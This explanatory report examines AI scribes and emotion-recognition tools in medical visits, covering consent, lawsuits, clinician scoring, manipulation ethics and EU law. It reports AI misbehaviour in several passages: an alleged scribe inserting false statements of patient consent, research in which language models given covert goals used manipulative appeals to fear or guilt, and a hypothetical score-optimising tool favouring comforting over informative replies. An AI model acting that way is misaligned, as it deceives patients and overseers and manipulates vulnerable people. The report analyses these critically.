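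The best evidence should come from UCLA Health in Los Angeles, which randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) is the registry entry for an analysis of the patients' surveys, whose main outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the physician explained things, listened, showed respect and spent enough time. The entry lists a protocol but no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

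Even a good scribe might show little effect in that analysis, which counts every surveyed visit to a physician who was offered a scribe, whether or not the physician used it. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, according to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which reports the original trial. If using a scribe raised the score by three points, the comparison would show a difference of about one.

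None of these surveys measures empathy specifically. Duke University's *Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes*, a study with 261 patients, was designed to do so. Its contact is Pollak, who led the count of oncologists' missed opportunities. Her team planned to record visits before and after clinicians received a scribe, ask patients how empathic the clinician had been, and count how often clinicians responded empathically to empathic opportunities. The registry lists the study as completed, but the results do not seem to be out yet. Without a control group, the study can't prove that a scribe makes doctors more empathic, but it could show whether doctors who stop typing respond to more of their patients' feelings and whether the patients notice.

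## What are patients and clinicians agreeing to when a visit is analysed?

Suppose the doctor of the man with the lung nodule had begun the visit by asking, "Do you mind if I record this, so that I don't have to type?" The man would probably have said yes. Software could then use the recording to draft the note, which is all he would have agreed to. But it could also estimate that he was frightened when he said "that's fine", and report to the doctor's manager that the doctor had interrupted him.

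### One recording, three uses

Drafting a note, inferring a patient's emotion and scoring a clinician can all start from the same audio, but they produce different information, often for different people. To agree to each use, a patient would need to know at least the following:

| What the patient needs to know | Drafting a note | Inferring emotion | Scoring the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produces | A transcript and a summary | An estimate such as "distressed", which may contradict what the patient said | Ratings such as the clinician's warmth or share of the talking |
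| Who sees it | The clinician, and perhaps staff at the scribe company | The clinician, and perhaps a second company | The clinician, and perhaps a manager |
| Whether it enters the medical record | Yes, after the clinician has checked it | The clinic has to decide, and later doctors may read it | It doesn't need to, but it may enter the clinician's staff file |
| How long the clinic keeps it | The note stays, even if the clinic deletes the audio | The estimate may outlast the audio, which leaves no way to check it | Long enough to show a trend, perhaps months |
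| How to refuse without losing care | The clinician writes the note unaided | The scribe stays on, but the emotion analysis is off | The clinic leaves the visit out of the scores |

A clinical note mostly repeats what the patient chose to tell the doctor, but an estimate of emotion may reveal something the patient had decided to keep private. The estimate is also harder to correct. A patient could easily show that a nodule is in his right lung and not his left, but he would have trouble proving that he had not been afraid.

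Software that scores clinicians often has to infer the patient's emotions. To judge whether a doctor responded to fear, it must first decide whether the patient showed fear. Some measures, such as the number of interruptions, don't require this. A patient who doesn't want their emotions inferred would therefore also have to ask how the clinic scores its doctors, and few patients would think to ask.

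If a clinic asks for consent to all three uses in a single question, a patient who objects to the emotion analysis has to refuse the scribe as well, and the doctor may then type throughout the visit. A separate setting for each use would avoid that.

### How the spine-clinic recordings were reused

Yeung and colleagues tested emotion recognition software on consultations that their hospital in Shenzhen had filmed for a quality improvement project promoting patient education and shared decision-making. The plan was to edit the videos so that nobody could identify the patients, then post them on Xiaohongshu, WeChat, TikTok and Bilibili. The researchers later extracted the audio for these tests and had Google's Gemini transcribe it through an online service.

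Yeung and colleagues cover consent in one sentence, reporting that the hospital's review board had approved the project and that staff sought patients' consent before recording. They do not describe any separate consent to emotion analysis. The original form may have been broad enough to cover it, or the board may have decided that de-identified recordings didn't require separate consent. The paper mentions only patients' consent, although about half of the speakers were relatives.

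People who had agreed to appear on TikTok still had some privacy to lose, because the videos showed only what they said and did, while the analysis attached a label such as "fear". Editing the picture doesn't hide the voice, and disguised voices would have been of little use for testing this software, so anyone who knew the speakers could probably still recognise them.

The reuse probably did little harm, because the researchers did not link the labels to anyone's care. Reuse could do more harm if a hospital used its recordings to coach or rank its doctors, and hospitals seem likely to face some pressure to find new uses. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation of a scribe in English hospitals and general practices, reported a recognised risk that organisations would find new uses as the software improved. The consent a patient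 gave in the first month might then not cover what happens to the audio in the second year.

### What companies have announced, and what is in use

Press Ganey, an American company that surveys patients for hospitals, has announced a plan to combine all three uses. It said it would analyse the content and tone of conversations from DAX Copilot, Microsoft's ambient scribe, alongside patients' survey answers. The stated aims include coaching clinicians and helping them communicate with more empathy. Fierce Healthcare's *Press Ganey partners with Microsoft in generative AI expansion* contrasts this with scribes that only write notes. The results would go into the platform where hospitals already track their survey scores, so managers might well see them.

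By October 2025, the plan did not appear to have become a product. *Transforming Clinical Workflows with Microsoft Dragon Copilot's Partner-Driven AI Innovations* (2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, listed Press Ganey among partners that had "signaled interest" in working through Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX Copilot.

Canary Speech, a company in Utah, is further along. According to HLTH's *Canary Speech, JubileeTV Partner to Embed AI Voice Biomarkers in At-Home Care* (2026), its software needs about 40 seconds of speech to produce "nondiagnostic" indicators of mood, stress, energy and cognitive function. Within Dragon Copilot, Canary receives the patient's audio, ideally during the visit, and sends back a card summarising its assessment for the clinician. The October 2025 post said this was still being validated with real clinicians and patients. Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale*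 (March 2026) named Canary among the developers of partner apps that hospitals could buy for Dragon Copilot.

Microsoft also said that more than 100,000 clinicians use its scribe, Dragon Copilot, but there seem to be no published figures for how many of them use Canary's app. So recording visits to draft notes is now common, while analysis of patients' mental states is on sale within at least one major scribe but may still be rare. Press Ganey has announced plans to analyse tone, but there is no published evidence of routine use.

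A patient who agrees to the scribe may not realise that it can pass information to a second company. According to the October post, Dragon Copilot can share the audio, clinical notes and the patient's relevant history with partners.

In O'Connell (2026), *Vocal Biomarkers*, Canary's chief executive describes a new mother who brings her baby for a six-week check and says that she is "doing great". The voice analysis rates her depression as high as the system can measure. If the rating was right, it could have led to help she would not have asked for, which is a good argument for such software. But this is a company's anecdote, not a study. It also raises a problem of consent, because a mother who agrees to a recording of her baby's check-up has not obviously agreed to a test for depression.

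### What patients think of emotion inference

*Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 600 US adults about how comfortable they would be with emotion recognition in 11 settings, including workplaces, schools, cars and border control. Respondents were most comfortable with it in health care, but their comfort was low even there.

Consent doesn't seem to remove people's unease about having their emotions inferred. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed 300 adults chosen to represent the US population and 385 people who belonged to minority genders, were people of colour or had a mental illness. Each participant judged 56 imagined scenarios combining two settings (work and health care), two kinds of data (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes. They were to assume in every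 scenario that the person had consented and the information would stay confidential. Their judgements were still mostly unfavourable, and leaned negative for all but one of the purposes in health care.

People's reactions differed significantly depending on the purpose of the inference, which is a good reason to ask about each use separately. The minority sample worried more about privacy than the general sample, but viewed uses that might improve their support or access to care more favourably. Participants were reacting to short descriptions, though, and people might feel differently about a doctor they had known for years.

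*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, which seems to draw on the same survey, analysed 395 people's open-ended answers. Some hoped the technology would improve diagnosis or help them tell a clinician things they found hard to say. Others feared wrong diagnoses, misuse of the results and having less say in their own care. A patient could reasonably hold both views, because the software might help a clinician understand someone who can't describe their feelings, but the clinician might also trust its reading over a patient's own account.

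Interviews give a better idea of what people would want to know. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 102 people in 2023: 20 adolescent patients, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law and related fields. The interviews covered tools that infer mental states from faces, voices, phones and wearable sensors. Many of these tools monitor people at home, so some of the interviewees' concerns would be weaker for a single recorded visit.

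One clinician described the appeal of these tools as "you can tell us things without actually telling us things", and found it a little creepy. Another pointed out that patients normally decide what to disclose, and that making this decision is a meaningful part of therapy. Many patients and caregivers were comfortable with clinical uses of the data but worried about other uses, such as an employer using a child's data to discriminate against them years later. Participants also warned that people who feel watched may hold things back, and that patients have little real choice if refusing to share data means getting worse care.

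Many of the researchers, clinicians and scholars thought that a single consent form at the start of care was out of date. Some preferred "dynamic consent", in which patients get ongoing explanations and can change their minds about particular uses. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that the patient and clinician agree in advance on what the software will monitor, who will be told the results and when, which results would lead to action, and what happens when the software and the patient disagree. The last item matters most for emotion inference, because a patient who says "I'm not anxious" needs to know whether the clinician will accept that or rely on the software's reading.

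Not everyone wants that much involvement. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a focus group study, one participant "could not care less" about being asked before AI analysed their data. Some were content to give one broad consent, while others wanted to be asked every time. Participants were more concerned about outside companies receiving their information than about only their own care team receiving it. A clinic could respect most of these preferences by asking once about the note and separately about anything beyond it.

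### Asking in a short visit

Getting a patient's consent takes time even when an AI scribe only writes the visit note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* drew on interviews with 17 family physicians in the Toronto area, five of whom the researchers also observed at work. Fifteen described the burden of introducing the scribe. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed 2 to 5 minutes of a 10 to 15 minute visit to explain it to a new patient. That is 13% to 50% of the visit, and the explanation did not cover emotion analysis or scores. The same physician could not confidently answer patients' questions about where the data went and who could see it.

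Seven of the 17 physicians suspected that the scribe made some patients hold back. One patient agreed to it and later asked the physician to switch it off. Another refused to have a sensitive problem recorded, even though his physician offered to delete the recording. The physician thought the patient didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him". If a scribe has that effect, software that assesses patients' feelings could have a stronger one, leaving it less honest speech to analyse. The study didn't interview patients, so the reasons given for their behaviour are the physicians' guesses.

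Some physicians avoided the problem by leaving the scribe out of visits they expected to be stressful. That is considerate, but a coaching tool built on the scribe would then miss many of the conversations in which empathy matters most. Mental health care may be an exception, since The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health practitioners increasingly use AI to record conversations.

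Physicians also changed how they spoke. Many described their findings aloud during examinations and summed up the visit at the end so that the scribe would capture everything, and ten of the 17 thought this helped patients understand their care. But they kept alarming thoughts until after the visit. One told a patient about a lump that needed further investigation, and later added that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and "concerning". Another waited until the patient had left, then typed an instruction to add that the patient had "very significant health anxiety". Doctors have always written such remarks in private. An emotion recognition system could add them to far more records, including those of patients whose doctor had noticed nothing.

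### Lawsuits over recording

Several American patients have sued, saying nobody asked for their consent. The best-documented case is against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, which began using Abridge, an ambient scribe, in April 2025. As de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Jose Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. According to the complaint, Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". The clinic allegedly apologised and told Saucedo that the audio could stay on the company's servers for about a month. By the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp would not comment on a pending case.

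If the allegation is true, the software documented an agreement that never happened, and a hospital that checked its records would have found nothing wrong. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second Californian case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with a similar claim about false statements of consent. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, also over Abridge, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* (2026). Another class action accuses health care providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

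In an Ohio case, a parent claims that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use families' conversations to improve its products without proper consent (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The parent also says that nobody told the family the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

These accusations are unproven and concern recording, note-writing and training AI. But a hospital that can't show patients agreed to a transcript would find it even harder to show they agreed to an estimate of their feelings.

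Patients may also be unable to check such an estimate against the audio. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to the recordings, and compared them to a clinician's handwritten notes. The comparison is reasonable when the recording only helps to produce a note that the patient can read. It is less reasonable when software has drawn conclusions from the patient's tone of voice, because the note doesn't contain that evidence.

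### What clinicians think of being scored

Clinicians are less free than patients to refuse, because their employer may choose the software. A doctor who wants help with notes might have to accept empathy scoring as part of the same product. Few studies have asked clinicians about AI empathy scores, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of feedback.

Many clinicians want feedback if it helps them improve. In *Patient and surgeon perspectives of a large-scale system for automated, real-time monitoring*, most surgeons saw information about patients' experience of shared decisions as a chance to reflect and communicate better. They were most interested in trends and combined scores. *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Sharing Video Recordings* reports a trial at a clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Some of the 14 clinicians felt more accountable when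 a camera was on and thought this was good for them. Clinicians also asked to see the recordings. In both studies the purpose was to help patients or improve care, and there was no sign that anyone's job was at stake.

People worry more about how others might use a recording. *Medical students' attitudes toward providing patients with audio recordings* surveyed about 220 students, who rated their concerns from 1 to 6. On average, they rated pressure on physicians at 5.24 and the use of recordings as evidence against physicians at 5.05. The students were imagining recordings that patients could take home, so practising doctors might be less anxious, or more anxious if their manager received scores from the analysis.

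In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers in other fields, who saw emotional monitoring by an employer as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that it could enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings that a job requires. Clinicians already do a lot of this work. If they were monitored, a nurse whose patient has just died might have to sound warm both for the next patient and for a score.

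Scores could also change what clinicians say. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a 2026 policy paper that favours using recordings to check the quality of care, warns that fear of later scrutiny could lead to defensive or performative speech. It adds that a transcript can protect a clinician in a dispute by showing sound reasoning. A doctor who knows that software counts validating phrases might perform empathy by saying "That must be hard" to every patient, which would raise the score whether or not the doctor had noticed how the patient felt.

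The surgeons' preference for combined scores makes statistical sense, but combining scores removes only some of the error. Suppose that a warmth rating for one visit is typically off by 1 point at random. Averaged over 100 visits, the typical error shrinks to a tenth of that:

1 / √100 = 0.1

Suppose the software also rates doctors with a certain accent 0.3 points too low. Averaging over more visits doesn't reduce that error, but it makes the wrong rating look more certain. The same is true if the software gives a psychiatrist a lower rating for interrupting when there are good reasons to. A doctor using the report for practice can ignore a rating that makes no sense, but a doctor whose pay or job depends on it can't.

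Published cases of hospitals disciplining clinicians over such scores are hard to find, perhaps only because the products are new. The same issue arose with an earlier tool for supervising mental health staff, which did not use AI. *What matters in mental health care?* reports that some supervisors thought a numerical score would document progress and could inform personnel decisions. Others firmly rejected it because staff might compete for a perfect score instead of discussing where they needed help. The designers left scores out of the final version, since employers had other ways to manage performance. A hospital that buys AI coaching could similarly send the reports only to the clinician and promise in writing that managers will not see them.

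## When does emotional guidance become manipulation?

A patient who agrees to emotion analysis may still object to what the clinician does with the result. Knowing that a patient is frightened makes it easier for a doctor to comfort him, but also to get him to sign a form.

### Persuasion, support and manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and evidence and leaving them to judge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that the persuader must be open about their goal. A surgeon who explains why an operation is safer than waiting is persuading the patient. Emotional support helps a person bear a feeling or put it into words, without aiming at any particular choice. Chida's supervisor gave this kind of support when he asked his patient what she was thinking.

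Manipulation is harder to define. Bioethicists have usually applied the word to all influence between rational persuasion and coercion, as Blumenthal-Barby (2012) explains in *Between Reason and Coercion*. By that definition, a comforting hand on the shoulder is manipulation, since it is neither an argument nor a threat.

Some philosophers define manipulation more narrowly, as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, call it hidden influence, meaning that people don't know how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Joel Rudinow's view that a manipulator works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* combines the two ideas, defining online manipulation as covert influence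 that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

Neither account is complete. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, but their targets usually notice them, so they aren't hidden. The idea of weakness covers guilt trips, but almost any feeling could count as a weakness, so it also matters whether the feeling makes the person reason worse.

### One frightened patient, three responses

Suppose that the second scan shows that the man's lung nodule has grown, and a surgeon recommends removing it. The software reports, correctly, that he is afraid. The surgeon could slow down and ask about the fear, choose that moment to seek his agreement to surgery, or use a phrase selected to raise the hospital's satisfaction score. To test for hidden influence, one can imagine the surgeon explaining the real reason aloud:

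| What the surgeon does | What a fully open surgeon would say |
|---|---|
| Asks about the fear | "The software suggested that you might be worried, so I wanted to ask." |
| Seeks agreement to surgery | "The software says you're frightened, so this is a good time to get your signature." |
| Uses the selected phrase | "I'm saying this because patients who hear it give us higher scores." |

Only the surgeon who asks about the fear could explain the approach to the patient without spoiling its effect. The question also helps the patient reason. He might say that his brother died after a similar operation, and the surgeon could then explain whether the same risk applies to him. The question doesn't push the patient towards either choice, so the surgeon isn't exploiting a weakness. But if nobody has told the patient about the software, part of the influence is still hidden.

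Seeking his agreement because he is afraid fails both tests. He doesn't know why the surgeon chose that moment, and fear can weaken a patient's ability to decide. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which pain, fear, anxiety or medication made it hard for patients to engage with the decision, so they left it to the doctor. This is weak evidence about fear alone, because one of the patients quoted was in pain and on morphine.

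Using the software's report to choose when to ask for agreement isn't always wrong. A surgeon who waits until the man is calmer also uses the report, but to help the man think. If the operation is urgent, there may be no time to wait. A surgeon who would have asked at that point even if the software had reported that the man was calm isn't exploiting his fear.

Manipulating a patient into surgery may be wrong even if the surgery is the best treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Many medical ethicists believe that manipulation undermines consent, although they disagree about which influences are manipulative.

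A hospital might go further and use the software to calm patients before they decide. *The ethics of managing affective and emotional states to improve informed consent* (2010) considers proposals to influence people's feelings so that they better understand what they are agreeing to. It concludes that too little is known to justify doing this systematically. The paper focuses on volunteers who expect too much benefit from a treatment, but the same caution seems reasonable for a frightened surgical patient.

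The phrase selected for its score is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose it is "You're in the best possible hands." The man hears a response to his fear and doesn't know that someone chose the phrase because of a survey. His fear probably makes him more receptive to it. But the phrase is meant to change only his survey answers, so it may do little harm unless it also stops him from asking about the risks.

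The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits this case better. He argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method gives those people good reasons for what they come to think, feel or do. Software that selects phrases only by their effect on scores does not check whether a patient has good reason to feel confident. If the surgeon means every word, the negligence lies with whoever chose the score as the software's goal.

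### Don't clinicians do this already?

Doctors reassure nervous patients before an injection, and therapists praise progress or help a client see a setback differently. A surgeon also has to choose some way to describe risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because he defines it broadly enough to include acts such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well. If clinicians may do all this unaided, it isn't obvious why using software should make it wrong.

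Part of this argument is that some influence is unavoidable, so clinicians may as well choose it deliberately. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. A surgeon can also reduce the effect of framing by saying that of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die, although one number still has to come first.

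A stronger reply, from a health-law defence of the EU's ban on some manipulative AI, is that the techniques are acceptable in themselves, but AI uses them without the safeguards that normally accompany them. A therapist influences patients intermittently, is accountable for that influence, and has learned to adapt it to what the patient wants. AI can influence people continuously and on a large scale, in ways they can't detect or resist, and it lacks a clinician's judgement about when to hold back.

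That reply is strongest against chatbots and apps that deal with patients directly. Some of it doesn't apply when a human clinician decides what to say. The patient hears the words only during the visit, so the influence isn't continuous. The clinician can also reject a bad suggestion, and is accountable if they use it.

Scale is still a concern because software could spread manipulation to far more patients than one doctor could. A doctor with a manipulative habit who sees 20 patients a day can affect only that many. If a company's software suggested one manipulative phrase a day to each of 10,000 clinicians, and half of them used it with one patient, it would reach 5,000 patients a day. Each hospital would see only a small part of the pattern.

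The influence may also be harder to detect than a chatbot's. People who know they are talking to a machine can be wary of it, but they will take a doctor's words as the doctor's own. The doctor may not know why the software suggested those words either. A careful doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading it, but can't tell from the wording alone whether the software suggested "You're in the best possible hands" to comfort the patient, fill the operating theatre or raise a score.

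A human clinician is a safeguard only if the clinician knows what the software is designed to achieve and is free to ignore it. Mishuris and colleagues add that clinicians need an incentive to catch problems. A surgeon whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores has little incentive to reject a phrase that raises them. Mishuris and colleagues also argue that hospitals should set rules for telling patients about AI assistance instead of treating disclosure as a courtesy.

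### Does knowing someone's emotion make persuasion work better?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether persuasion works better on patients when it is tailored to an emotion that software has inferred. The closest studies involve people who aren't patients or tailor persuasion to other kinds of information.

*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) tested a robot that adapted its emotional manner to each person it talked to. People noticed the adaptation, but it did not make the robot more persuasive. The experiment measured only whether people said they agreed with the robot, and it took place where they normally studied, so it is weak evidence of how a frightened person facing an operation would respond.

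In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people more often than human persuaders did, both when it was told what its targets knew and wanted and when it had to find out. The study had 152 participants and did not involve emotions. Findings on tailoring messages to people's psychological profiles are mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

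Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 online participants in Britain, the United States and India. In a health task, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one of them, while others read cards that favoured one. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, the AI got more people to switch to the supplement it promoted than the cards did. But the people who talked to it were not significantly more willing than the card readers to give up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement. The participants were not patients, and the AI did not adapt to their emotions.

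It is easy to tell an AI to steer someone's feelings covertly. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) used a short paragraph of instructions to tell a conversational agent to evoke a chosen emotion in the user without naming it, and to stop when it judged that it had succeeded or after five exchanges. It is unknown whether such steering changes medical decisions. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to bypass someone's reasoning is a harm in itself, even if the attempt fails. If they are right, a hospital can forbid exploiting fear without first having proof that it works.

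### Are prompted words insincere?

A doctor's words are sincere if the doctor means them, even if someone else wrote them. Many people who say "I'm sorry for your loss" mean it, though none of them invented the phrase.

*Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005) treats doctors' empathy as emotional labour, like that of flight attendants and bill collectors. The University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) explains the two techniques that the paper recommends. In surface acting, a doctor displays a feeling that they don't have. In deep acting, the doctor uses imagination and emotional memories to produce the feeling. An AI prompt could lead to either. A prompt such as "He may be afraid of the operation" gives the surgeon something to imagine, but a surgeon can read a ready-made sentence aloud without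 imagining anything.

Surface acting may work worst with the patients who most need comfort. Yagil and Shnapper-Cohen (2016), in *When authenticity matters most*, surveyed 46 hospital physicians and 230 of their patients. Among patients who were very distressed, and among those who had known their physician longer, patients were less satisfied when their physicians regulated their emotional displays more. An AI that suggests what to say when it detects distress would therefore be coaching clinicians when patients seem to mind a managed display. But the study can't show that the display caused the dissatisfaction, and regulating emotions can also include hiding irritation.

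Patients may not always be able to tell when empathy is insincere. *Building Authentic Connection in the Patient-Physician Relationship* quotes a textbook's warning that insincere words meant to manipulate a patient will probably backfire, while patients tend to forgive awkward but genuine ones. A student in *Medical students’ experiences when empathizing with patients’ emotional issues* said that patients quickly notice "fake empathy". Both claims are opinions. In an online experiment, *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, people rated physicians who displayed empathic behaviour, such as eye contact, as warmer and more competent. The researchers had arranged that behaviour, so it can impress strangers whatever the physician feels.

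Surface acting may also harm clinicians. *Emotional labor and burnout among nurses in Iran* cites a South Korean study that linked surface acting, but not deep acting, to burnout. *The Level and Outcomes of Emotional Labor in Nurses*, a scoping review, linked emotional labour as a whole to more burnout but also to less depression and less workplace violence. It also cites a study in which mothers had a better birth experience when midwives used deep acting. If these links are causal, a tool that helps clinicians understand a patient's fear would be better for both patients and clinicians than one that supplies lines to say.

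### When the score becomes the target

Grading empathy in medical training can pressure students to express empathy they don't feel. Students training as physician associates described this pressure in *‘I’m sorry to hear that’*. One got negative feedback in a practice exam for not showing empathy in a situation where they wouldn't have shown it to a real patient. Another called empathic statements a way to "tick the box". The students expected to show empathy differently with real patients, but AI that scores clinicians' empathy could bring the same pressure into every visit.

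According to *Social model of emotional labour and client satisfaction*, healthcare organisations that want more satisfied clients pay special attention to whether staff show genuine emotion. But a hospital that rewards staff for seeming genuine gives them a reason to fake their emotions.

Software can cause a similar problem without anyone intending to manipulate patients. Suppose that it has learned the average satisfaction score, out of 100, that follows each of two replies to the man with the nodule. The scores are invented:

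- "There's about a one in three chance that this is cancer. What worries you most about the operation?" scores 88.
- "You're in the best possible hands, and we'll take care of everything" scores 93.

Both replies can be truthful, but only one gives the man information he needs and invites him to ask questions. If the software is designed only to improve the score, it will always suggest the other, more comforting reply.

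Some evidence suggests that a goal alone can lead an AI to use manipulative language. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy experiments, some versions of the AI had a secret goal but were not told to manipulate anyone, and were told not to deceive. Even so, 8.8% of their replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% when the instructions called for such tactics. Another AI model judged which replies were manipulative, and persuading someone about a policy is a different goal from pleasing a patient. Still, a hospital can't assume that an AI coach will make only harmless suggestions because its goal looks harmless.

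Mishuris and colleagues warn that a tool could raise average satisfaction while leaving some patients further behind in what they understand. A hospital could guard against this by measuring understanding as well. Suppose that 80% of patients can name the main risk of surgery after the informative reply and 50% after the comforting one. With equal weight on satisfaction and understanding, the informative reply wins:

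informative reply = (88 + 80) / 2 = 84

comforting reply = (93 + 50) / 2 = 71.5

That would be a better target, although surgeons could then drill patients on the main risk and neglect the others.

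## What does the law allow?

EU law treats patients and doctors differently, even when the same microphone records both. A hospital may generally use AI to infer a patient's emotions if it tells the patient, but it mostly may not infer a doctor's, because the doctor is at work. Illinois law instead protects psychotherapy clients from emotion detection, but not patients at ordinary medical visits.

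### What the EU's ban covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. Both the company that sells such a system and the hospital that uses it can break the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed official interpretation, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

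The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly to include attitudes, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by reporting that a nurse has an angry attitude instead of that she is angry. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states. Detecting a smile or a raised voice isn't emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer a feeling, so an interruption counter like ReflectLive's is legal.

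Social signals are harder to classify. ConverSense rates clinicians' warmth and engagement from sound without naming an inner emotion. But the Commission's examples of banned emotion recognition include a school inferring students' interest and attention, which are very close to engagement. Warmth could well be covered too, as an attitude. Dominance may have the best chance of falling outside the ban.

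The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The AI Act defines this as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gestures or way of typing. Inferring emotion from written text is outside the ban, so an LLM that reads a transcript and marks where the patient seemed frightened is probably legal. Some doubt remains because the Commission's example is about the tone of an article, not transcribed speech. The doubt grows if a developer adds timestamps that show the patient's pauses, because the rhythm of speech is a behavioural characteristic, like the rhythm of typing.

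*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes another uncertainty, over what counts as biometric data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The Commission applies the AI Act's wider definition, but a recital in the Act says the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court followed the recital, software that infers emotion from a voice but cannot identify the speaker might escape the ban. The analysis also finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. An ambient scribe with an emotion feature would raise the same question.

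A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do their jobs, so the term covers a ward, a home visit and a video call. Employees, contractors and trainees are treated alike. In the Commission's example, a call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees' voices.

The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for training, an exception that does not appear in Article 5(1)(f). A call centre may use it for an employee's personal training if the personnel department doesn't see the results and they can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. By the same logic, a hospital could legally use the software to give a doctor a private report on how irritated he had sounded, but only if it kept the report from his managers. A court might not accept this exception, though, because the Commission can't add exceptions to the Act.

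The Commission similarly permits emotion recognition in students' role-play if the results can't influence their evaluation or certification. A medical school could therefore use a webcam to show a student how anxious her face looked while she practised with a simulated patient, but it couldn't use that reading to mark her exam.

A hospital would probably fail if it argued that rating doctors' voices has a medical purpose because patients benefit from empathy. The Commission interprets therapeutic use as the use of medical devices with a CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. The use must also be strictly necessary for the medical purpose, with no less intrusive alternative. A hospital could analyse the doctor's words instead or send the doctor on a course, and there is little evidence that scoring a doctor's tone helps patients.

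The exception doesn't cover software that detects burnout among staff either, even though burnout affects their health. To make coaching less distracting, a tool might hold back its prompts whenever the doctor sounded stressed. The ban could block that feature too, unless the hospital could show that the stress posed a specific danger.

### Does the ban protect patients?

Lawyers disagree about how far the ban on emotion recognition extends. The Future of Privacy Forum takes it to cover workers and students, and treats all other emotion recognition as high-risk but legal. Under a stricter interpretation in health-law scholarship, inferring emotions from biometric data is generally illegal unless the narrow medical exception applies. On that view, a hospital would break the ban if it used AI to judge which patients looked angry and used those judgments to decide how soon to treat them.

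The wording gives the stricter view some support. The ban protects "a natural person", not just "a worker", and a hospital is a workplace. The Commission also explains the ban by pointing to the imbalance of power at work and in education, and a sick person may depend on a doctor at least as much as an employee depends on a manager.

But the guidelines clearly favour the narrower view. The Commission states that the ban doesn't apply outside work and education, and its call-centre example shows that a person doesn't gain protection just by dealing with someone who is at work. Its list of uses outside the ban also includes "medical practitioners using emotion recognition systems during an examination at their workplace", which is almost exactly the case of a doctor using a coaching tool with the man with the nodule.

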